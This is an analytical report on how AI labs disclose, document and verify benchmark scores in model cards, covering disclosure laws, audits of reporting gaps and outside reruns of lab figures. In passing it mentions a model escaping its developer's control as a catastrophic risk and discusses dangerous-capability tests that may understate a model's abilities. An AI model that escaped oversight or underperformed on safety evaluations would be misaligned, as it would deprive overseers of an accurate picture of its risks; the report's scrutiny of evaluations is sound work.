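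The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through routes such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A developer has to include a coding exam score in the report only if it used that exam to assess such a risk. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban would usually not cover an exaggerated mathematics score.

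Senate Bill 53 would nonetheless have weakened both excuses from 2025. It has no exemption for releases that a company calls experimental, and it defines a frontier model by computing power rather than by how advanced the company considers it. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power went into a model. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have required a report.

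The law can also apply to staged releases, because it defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If Carbon exceeds the computing threshold and the first cyber defenders received it to use in their daily work, Google had to publish its report by the time they received it, rather than on 10 November. If they received it mainly to test it, the duty came later. Google may also have published the report outside its card index, so Carbon's absence from the index doesn't show that the company broke the law.

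The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their evaluations but not to publish the results. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required them to keep technical documentation that covers testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information about what it can and can't do. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed account of the evaluation methods, criteria and metrics. These duties could easily cover ordinary capability benchmarks, but the public has no right to see the documentation. The only document about the model that Article 53 requires every provider to publish is a summary of its training data, and some open models are exempt from the technical documentation requirement.

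Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter provides a standard documentation form and encourages companies to consider publishing what they enter in it. Under its safety chapter, makers of models with systemic risk send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, but publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

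New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, including the public report at deployment.

| Rules | What the public gets | What only officials get | Ordinary capability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Not required |
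| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, on request | Covered in part, but not public |
| EU Code of Practice | Summary of the risk report, where necessary | Full risk report | Only where relevant to systemic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Transparency report similar to California's | Incident reports | Not required |

A company could therefore comply with all of these rules and still publish benchmark scores without explaining how it got them.

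### Replies to the argument

Some critics doubt that a model card deserves much trust, because the company writes it about its own product. *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an anonymous post on the blog The AI Downside, compares cards to a manufacturer's brochure. It points out that Mitchell and colleagues admitted the problem when they proposed model cards. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creators' integrity, and they doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading presentations of results.

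This is a good reason not to treat a card as an audit, but without one, readers would be left with the launch post, which the same company also writes. A card at least makes specific claims that others can contradict, and sometimes the card itself includes the contradictory evidence. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI chose to publish both results, but a reader can't know whether it would have published a more awkward disagreement.

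Cards can also be long and still omit what readers need. Mowshowitz approved of Google pairing a short card for Argon with a long safety report, but he found the report frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant. The newsletter post *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* argued in 2025 that competition had turned system cards into documents mostly about safety, with an occasional performance benchmark. Audits of published cards also find large gaps in what they disclose.

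This objection weakens the argument more than the complaint about self-interest does. If a typical card has little on capability benchmarks, a reader who wants to check a coding score loses little when the card is missing. One page listing the harness, the number of attempts and the reasoning effort would help this reader more than 200 pages on other subjects. A reader who wants to know what the model does badly loses more, since companies do publish such results in their cards.

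Companies can also defend a late card as part of a staged release, because a preview model may change before the final version and some tests may still be running. When the Gemini 3 Pro card leaked in November 2025, BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025) warned readers not to treat its scores as official until Google released the final card, which might have different numbers. A company that publishes too early may have to correct its card, and critics may then accuse it of misleading people.

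That justifies a delay for unfinished tests, but not for the conditions of tests whose scores the company has already published. Google had to choose a prompt, a harness and a number of attempts before it could fill in any of the 17 rows for Carbon, and it could have published those choices on the same day in a provisional card. If the model changed later, a dated revision could give the new results next to the old ones.

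A missing card is only weak evidence that a company is hiding bad results. If half of all launches involved an embarrassing result, and companies withheld the card in 30% of those cases and 20% of the others, a missing card would raise the chance of an embarrassing result only from 50% to 60%. If a company withholds cards for all its experimental models, a missing card for one of them is no evidence at all. Google may have had such a rule in early 2025. Its index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, the company released only as an experiment.

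## How much do published model cards disclose about their benchmarks?

Model cards usually name the benchmark behind each score, but they seldom give enough detail for a reader to rerun the test. Since 2025, several researchers have audited model cards, technical reports and launch posts for missing information. Some looked for the evidence behind individual claims, some counted how often a particular setting was omitted, and others compared whole reports with a checklist. Their percentages differ widely, partly because they read different documents and applied different standards.

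### Claims that a reader could check

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines whether outsiders can validate a lab's claims using only what the lab released alongside them. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers on a six-field reproducibility rubric. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and lack of access to something an outsider would need.

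OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, which may not have been in Chaudhury's sample, has examples of all three problems. OpenAI writes that "in one evaluation" Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, but doesn't name the evaluation. It says each score is the highest achieved at any reasoning effort, but the tables don't show which effort produced it. Eight rows of the tables are labeled "internal", so outsiders would need OpenAI's help to run those tests.

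Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. If the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share of verifiable claims could be from about 11% to 31%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because claims from the same document tend to have the same faults. The audit also combines safety and reliability claims with performance claims, so the 21% doesn't apply to benchmark scores alone.

A larger audit had somewhat more favorable results. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many developers' models. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and about 42% in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported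 and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

These results are consistent with Chaudhury's, since a developer can support a claim well without giving readers a way to check it. The HELM reports probably also raised Mahule's figure, because they come from outside evaluators, who have more reason than a developer to write down how they ran a test.

### The settings needed for a rerun

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used software to do the checking on a much larger scale. They assembled about 102,000 reported results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Each entry in their main count combines a model, a benchmark and an exact metric, because a benchmark's name is often too vague. For example, they cite the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. In the database, that score is an accuracy figure from Artificial Analysis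 on a particular version, MATH-500.

The software checked each entry for the minimum information a tester would need to repeat the run. For an ordinary benchmark, this was the temperature and the maximum output length. For an agent benchmark, it also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one required item. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agent benchmark entry included an evaluation plan or limits on the run.

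This is a low standard. It doesn't require the random seed, the hardware or, it seems, even the prompt, so an entry could meet it and still be impossible to repeat closely.

Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings than outside testers did. The database had results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the outside testers' rows contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' rows contained 0.0%.

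That zero probably understates what the labs disclose, because OpenAI and Google both publish some of their methods outside their model cards, and a database that picked up only the scores would miss them. Reuel and colleagues gathered their results from scraped leaderboards, volunteers, and converters for three evaluation software packages. A converter can copy the temperature from the record of a run. A developer's score is more likely to come from a table in a card or a blog post, and whoever copies the table can easily miss the footnotes. Some of the gap between 16.6% and zero may therefore come from how each kind of result was collected.

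The same problem affects Reuel and colleagues' findings about the benchmarks themselves. The median benchmark had only three of 28 description fields filled in (10.7%). But the software draws much of that description from automatically generated benchmark cards, and it had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark is almost certainly one without a card. One field, on whether a benchmark or model is still maintained, was empty throughout. That field is unique to the new system and developers fill it in voluntarily, so the missing entries don't show what developers had published elsewhere.

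Reuel and colleagues argue instead that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is true for someone comparing models on leaderboards, who sees the same blanks. But it doesn't show that the labs never published the settings. The 96.5% figure is better evidence that the settings are hard to find than that labs withhold them, and it probably overstates how much they withhold.

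### Scores from more than one source

Readers who can't find the settings will rarely find a second party's score to compare in the *Evaluation Cards* database, where only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark.

Most of these single scores seem to come from outside testers rather than the labs themselves. The share that only the developer had reported was 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. The agent benchmarks are the most worrying because their scores depend heavily on the harness, so a second score would be most useful for them.

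Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often the parties disagree, and they are easy to confuse:

| What they counted | Number of cases | Share that diverged by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model and benchmark with more than one reporting party | About 900 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores on one metric from more than one organisation | 181 | 51.9% (94 groups) |

The 7.2% is about 65 combinations, which is compatible with the 94 diverging groups because a single combination may include several metrics. The 7.2% is probably also calculated over many cases where the parties used different metrics, so no disagreement could show up. The 51.9% therefore looks like the better estimate of how often two organisations disagree when they report the same thing, but it is based on 181 groups that happened to be in the database and may not be typical.

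A divergence can also occur without anyone making a mistake, because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance. On an AIME mathematics exam with 30 questions, a gap of two questions exceeds it. If a model had an 85% chance of solving each question, two honestly reported single runs would differ by at least two questions nearly 60% of the time. On a test with thousands of questions, a 5% gap would be much harder to attribute to chance.

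### Who produced the rivals' scores

Developers also publish scores for competing models, and readers need to know where those scores came from. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined the sources of such scores in 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers reran the competing models under one setup for only eight of the reports. In 22 reports, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

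The Mistral 7B report did well on both points. Its developers reran every comparison model with their own software and mentioned an independent human evaluation. Developers can't always rerun a competitor's model, because they may have no way to run it, so Türkoğlu asks them to mark any scores they copy.

In its Astra launch post, OpenAI explains some of the rival models' scores in footnotes, but most have no footnote. In one, OpenAI says that the Claude scores on BenchCAD, a design benchmark, reflect three changes to the test, which Anthropic describes in its system card. In another, OpenAI says that it ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself.

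Türkoğlu's sample represents open models over several years better than it represents current flagships, since it goes back to 2020 and includes only 12 reports from 2025 and 2026. It probably also overstates how much open models in general disclose, because it was drawn from the Hugging Face software library, where 80 of 171 model designs had no link to a paper and were therefore excluded.

The language models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol coded each report separately, and a third, Grok 4.7, settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that every passage the models quoted was in the report. On questions about reruns, copied scores and outside evaluations, the two coders agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.88. (Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.) The counts of eight and 22 are provisional because both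 coders could make the same mistake, and no human has yet checked whether the models interpreted the passages correctly.

### Gaps in the most detailed reports

Officials and safety researchers closely read the results of labs' dangerous-capability tests, which may give labs more reason to document those tests well than to document their sales benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed at the time.

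For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored the reports independently. All three then settled any differences and gave the companies a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met by at least one report for at least one test, but no report came close to meeting all 16 for a single test. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, and eight of 22 for a test with long written answers. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most five of 19.

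Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some form of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, but they left out different information. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled intervals.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. For instance, no company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusion. The missing elicitation details matter most, because a low score is reassuring only if the company tried hard to bring out the model's full ability.

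Reed and colleagues also show that a score can mislead readers even when the company discloses the test's format. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct option per question. SecureBio, the test's creator, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have been close to the ceiling, which would have hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have warned that it was departing from it. But the case shows why a model card needs to explain what a test can detect, as well as how the company ran it.

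The study covers one type of test in three company reports, all written before STREAM existed. Some details were also sensitive, although Reed and colleagues gave credit for information that a company withheld for security reasons if a third party vouched for it. The results don't show how the same companies document coding or mathematics scores, or how they report biological tests today.

### Astra's hallucination score

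In a more recent example, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra lists rates on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better), with no scores for rival models. Anka Reuel, lead author of *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy, both of Stanford, looked for the method in Astra's system card. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, they said they found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

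The card's table of contents is consistent with the complaint about detail. The section on hallucinations begins on page 19 and has one subsection, on "cases flagged by users", and the next section begins on page 20. That leaves little room to explain how OpenAI built the test, ran it and graded the answers. The two researchers may still have missed an item count, since a number is easy to overlook, and the table of contents can't confirm that the card lacks one.

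If the benchmark had 1,000 items, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an eight-point improvement over Sol. With 100 items and independent results, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points, so the improvement would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

It isn't clear what OpenAI counted as a hallucination. The card's subsection title suggests conversations in which users had reported an error. But the launch post lists the benchmark among its alignment results and mentions a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which measures a model's misleading claims about its own abilities. The unnamed evaluation with a threefold improvement could be the same one, since 12.2 is about three times 4.2. If so, the 4.2% has little to do with how often Astra gets facts wrong. TNW reports that the hallucination rate on a separate knowledge benchmark from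 Artificial Analysis fell from 92% to 51%. Both results suggest an improvement, but a customer who took 4.2% for a general error rate could be badly mistaken.

According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that the published rate also changed on launch day, from 4.2% to 2% by 5.20 p.m. and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. That variation is about as large as the rate itself, though it would be minor for a score of 80%.

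OpenAI's thin account of the hallucination benchmark is harder to excuse because it documented other tests in the same card much better. It gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests and explains that half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training. For a simulation of misbehaviour in coding work, it states that it used more than 54,000 tasks. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on the HealthBench medical tests because the earlier runs had been misconfigured, and said so in the change log. It also warns that the figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and so may differ from their launch scores.

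### Is disclosure getting worse?

The longest series of measurements comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average of 37 for the ten companies in the original edition. The average rose to 58 in 2024. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their average was 41 according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), or 40 according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

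Part of the fall comes from four companies that were new to the list in 2025: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine averaged about 50, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop. The researchers also changed the indicators for the first time and made several stricter, which would lower the score of a company that disclosed as much as before.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% of those approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and may have missed some of it despite using an AI agent to search for more. Still, seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower. OpenAI fell by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Stricter indicators could explain a small fall more easily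 than one as large as Mistral's.

The index also covers much besides benchmarks, such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release, so even a real decline in it wouldn't prove that labs describe their benchmarks less well. Stanford CRFM reports that Google, OpenAI and four other companies scored zero in the category for basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, but an outsider can rerun a benchmark through a company's API without knowing either.

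The index shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. IBM scored 95, ten points above the highest score in 2024. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because their customers ask for this information before they buy.

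## Do outside reruns confirm the labs' figures?

Outsiders who don't know exactly how a developer produced a score can still check it by running the benchmark with their own prompts and settings. A close match suggests that the undisclosed details made little difference, but a mismatch is harder to interpret.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

The best evidence that labs report their scores accurately comes from Epoch AI, which compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, with its own runs. It used the strongest model it had tested from each of eight developers, and all eight models were released between 2023 and 2025. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The scores, standard errors and gaps below are in percentage points.

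| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.54 |
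| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 0.32 |

For each model, Epoch AI treated its own score as the true value and divided the gap between it and the developer's score by its own standard error. For GPT-5 this gives 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least that large would occur 59% of the time, a p-value of 0.59. The usual threshold for significance is a p-value below 0.05, and none of the eight models is close to it. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare, and it found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

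### What the comparison could miss

A gap counts as significant here only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 for DeepSeek R1. With a standard error of 2.7, a lab that inflated its score by five points would pass the test slightly more than half the time, and a lab that inflated it by three points would pass about four times in five.

Of the seven scores that developers published themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time.

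Epoch AI's standard errors are also too large for this purpose. They include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but the labs and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Only the variation between runs matters, which was 1.6 points for a single run in the earlier example of a model with 38 uncertain questions. If real models vary about as much, the average gap has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on how many runs Epoch AI averaged. The 1.1-point gap could then be chance, but an average inflation of more than about three points looks unlikely. A small upward bias could also arise without dishonesty, because a lab that tests several levels of reasoning effort and publishes the highest score, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, will benefit a little from luck.

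Taking one model per developer left out at least one large mismatch. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI thinks the settings differed but couldn't tell which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature. Outside scores can also be too low. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, and one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15% on a test where random guessing would average 25%.

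Outside evaluators don't always agree with each other. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported scores three to four points below Google's published 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models, and said Artificial Analysis had found the same. In the table, Epoch AI's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro is only 1.6 points below Google's 86.4%.

Outside reruns match the labs' figures more closely for newer models. LabIndex, a site that tracks AI benchmarks, gives Artificial Analysis's June 2026 results as 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.5% for GPT-5.5. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists the developers' own scores as 94.3% and 93.6%. Both gaps amount to less than half a question. But LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that as many as 8% of the questions may be faulty, so scores this high leave little room for models to differ or for labs to exaggerate.

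### Other benchmarks

A broader comparison is less favourable to the labs. For *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow at the AI safety research programme SPAR, matched developers' scores with outside scores for 194 combinations of model and benchmark. He found that the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese labs.

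That average probably overstates how much labs exaggerate. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases. Where the records lacked details of the method, a language model also judged whether the two tests were comparable. Reuel and colleagues found that public records usually lack such details. Donahue's own audit listed 27 methodological problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. If the developer's score came from a high reasoning setting and the outsider's from a low one, the difference would look like exaggeration.

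The average may not describe a typical pair either, because a minority of large gaps pull it up. SPAR illustrates the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, whose two GPQA scores differ by 0.2 points, and wrongly calls this difference typical of the average.

Reruns of small open models avoid some of these problems because the tester can load the same published checkpoint. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by gradually filling in a passage, compares 18 such reruns with the scores that competing developers had published. The median difference was about two points. LLaDA-8B almost exactly matched its published score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and scored one point higher than published on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

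Two coding scores differed by about 13 points between the published figures and the reruns. Dream-7B, for example, scored 44.5% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with a published 57.9%. The developers' scripts generated the answers differently, or cleaned them up differently before grading. Scores seem to reproduce best when the answer is a letter or a number, which needs less processing by the surrounding software.

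### Agents

Agentic tests depend much more on the software around the model, and outside reruns of them have had mixed results. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.5 as 88.0%. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the model at 83.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a plainer harness from the benchmark's makers. The choice of harness can't easily explain the 4.6-point gap between OpenAI's score and the Codex result, since Codex is OpenAI's own, but the reasoning effort or time limits may have differed. Anthropic's reported score for Claude Fable 5, 84.3%, was closer to the leaderboard's results of 83.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 80.4% in Terminus 2.

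Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version with 66 tasks, allows a comparison of newer models. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, from a company that supports the benchmark, lists leaderboard scores obtained in Claude Code and Codex. Artificial Analysis ran every task three times. It used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that is the same for every model, according to a post of its that The Code, a newsletter, has archived. The scores are in per cent:

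| Model | Developer's score | Leaderboard | Rerun in mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 64.8 ± 3.1 | not in the September results |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 58.2 ± 2.8 | 59.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 ± 3.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3 | 53.9 ± 3.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 37.3 ± 3.8 | 39.9 |

Every developer's score is within about two points of the leaderboard score, and three of the five are lower. The two figures for Sol are identical, perhaps because one was copied from the other, so that row may not be an independent check. In the minimal harness, OpenAI's two models did slightly better than OpenAI claimed, and the Claude models did three to four points worse than Anthropic claimed. Gaps of this size could be chance on 66 tasks, but they would also appear if Claude models gain more from Anthropic's harness than OpenAI's models gain from OpenAI's.

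Anthropic's claim for Opus 5.5 has less support. In late November, the third-highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* was 64.1%, and Opus 5.5 was not in the top three. If Artificial Analysis had tested the model by then, its score was at least 2.3 points below Anthropic's figure.

Artificial Analysis also came close to OpenAI's scores on AutomationBench, a test of office work from the software company Zapier. In Artificial Analysis's run of 657 hidden tasks, Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule on 41.6%, Fable 5.1 on 32.1% and Opus 5 on 28.3%. OpenAI's launch table had 41.4%, 31.4% and 26.9%. The match would be even more reassuring if OpenAI used public tasks, because a model that had trained on them should do worse on hidden ones.

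The largest discrepancy is on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI both give Fable 5.1 a score of 52.6%, but Snorkel AI lists it at 40.0%. Safety filters might explain the gap. According to R&D World, they stopped Fable 5, Fable 5.1's predecessor, on 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench 2.1 trials, and a tester who didn't set up the fallback to an older model would have to count each refusal as a failure. A harsher test can't explain the gap, because Astra and Opus 5.5 score 3.5 and 4.6 points higher on Snorkel AI's list than their developers claimed.

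### Scores for rivals

A lab that publishes a rival's score has a reason to prefer a low one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model". Anthropic's launch table, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表*, gives Astra 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same score OpenAI had claimed. Anthropic almost certainly copied the figure, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The figure was still fair to OpenAI, because Artificial Analysis's 59.1% is higher by only two or three of its 198 attempts.

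OpenAI was fair to Anthropic on this test too. It gave Opus 5 52.6%, slightly more than Anthropic's own figure of 52.3%. It claimed a 2.1-point lead for Astra over Fable 5.1, compared with 7.1 points in Artificial Analysis's results and 0.3 on the leaderboard.

Anthropic reported an AutomationBench score of 28.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reported only 18.1%. The cause isn't clear, but the two labs may have used different versions of the test or different effort levels. Astra's improvement over Sol appears to be 23 points using OpenAI's figure for Sol, rather than 13 using Anthropic's.

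When a lab copies a rival's score into its own table, the two scores may come from different tests. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Opus 5 by 72.6% to 70.2% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Anthropic reports 74.0% for Opus 5, which would reverse the order. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used a subset of tasks that work offline, and that the benchmark's creators produced the Claude scores. It also rejected Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. Both Opus 5 scores may be accurate, but only the 70.2% is comparable with Astra's score.

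Rerunning the rival's model under one set-up solves that problem, but the tester has little reason to find the settings that suit a competitor. *dQwen3.5* used one fixed method of generating answers for every model, and Dream-7B lost 13 points as a result. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models on HealthBench Professional. Using one grader for all the models is sensible, but an outsider would want to know whether a different grader would give the same ranking.

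A competitor's unfavourable rerun can still be right. R&D World reports that Anthropic got about 83% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, five points below OpenAI's claim and just below Fable 5's 84.3%. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the official leaderboard lists nearly the same score for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own harness.

### When a lab's score is too low

METR's benchmark RE-Bench gives models research engineering problems from AI development. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's solution. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, reports that Anthropic got 0.21 from "Sonnet 3.6" on a subset of these tasks, while METR had got 0.51. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's tests, an improvement of 0.03, which is a tenth of the 0.30 difference between Anthropic's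 and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6.

"Sonnet 3.6" is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's score for this model was ten points higher than Epoch AI's on GPQA, a test that helps to sell the model, but lower than METR's on RE-Bench, which helps to judge its dangers. One model is too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, possibly for a good reason, and objects that the company didn't explain.

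A low score is evidence of safety only if the company tried about as hard to get a high one as a capable misuser would. If a company had decided to add safeguards to any model that scored above 0.4 on RE-Bench, it would have released this model without them based on the 0.21 score. METR's 0.51 would then have shown that the model needed them. Users can also build better harnesses after release, so even a well-run test needs a margin of safety.

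Stein-Perlman gives two larger examples. When other researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He doesn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but the company's results had not ruled out that possibility. Google DeepMind raised a score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

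The second case is partly a change of definition, much like moving from pass@1 to pass@k. With ten independent attempts, a 10% success rate per attempt gives about a 65% chance of at least one success. The higher figure is more relevant if a misuser can recognise a working result and easily try again, and less so if a failed attempt would expose them. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded once in ten attempts, reasoning that developers could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate quite easily.

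Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic count. The examples show that a lab can badly underestimate a model, but not how often this happens.

### What outsiders have rerun

Outsiders have rerun multiple-choice tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU many times, and their scores are usually within a few points of the labs'. The same seems true of mathematics problems with short answers, though the evidence comes mostly from small open models. Among agent benchmarks, reruns of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench have so far agreed well with the labs' scores, but Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science have each had at least one substantial mismatch.

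Even on popular benchmarks, few models have both a developer's score and an outsider's. In the database that Reuel and colleagues assembled, only 12 of the 401 models with a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had both. Cost is one obstacle to rerunning agentic tests. Snorkel AI says running Terminal-Bench 4.0 costs about $4,700 for Opus 5.5 and $9,600 for Sonnet 5, a much weaker model that used more than twice as many tokens.

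Outsiders have hardly tried to rerun the labs' dangerous-capability tests, and they have no access to the labs' internal benchmarks. They can also usually test only the released product, which may not be the model the lab tested, as in the dispute over o3's scores reported in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

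## Can a real score misdescribe the model that was released?

A lab can run a benchmark properly, report the result accurately and still mislead customers about the model they are getting. It may have tested a version it never released, or chosen the best score from many versions or runs. It can also revise the figures after readers have seen them.

### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, four months before the public could use it. ARC Prize had tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's post *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% on the benchmark's 100 semi-private tasks. GPT-4o had scored 5% on the benchmark. With about 172 times as much computation,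 and 1,024 samples per task instead of six, the preview scored 87.5%. Few customers would pay for the larger run, which cost $4,560 per task according to the post and an estimated $20,000 according to the later paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

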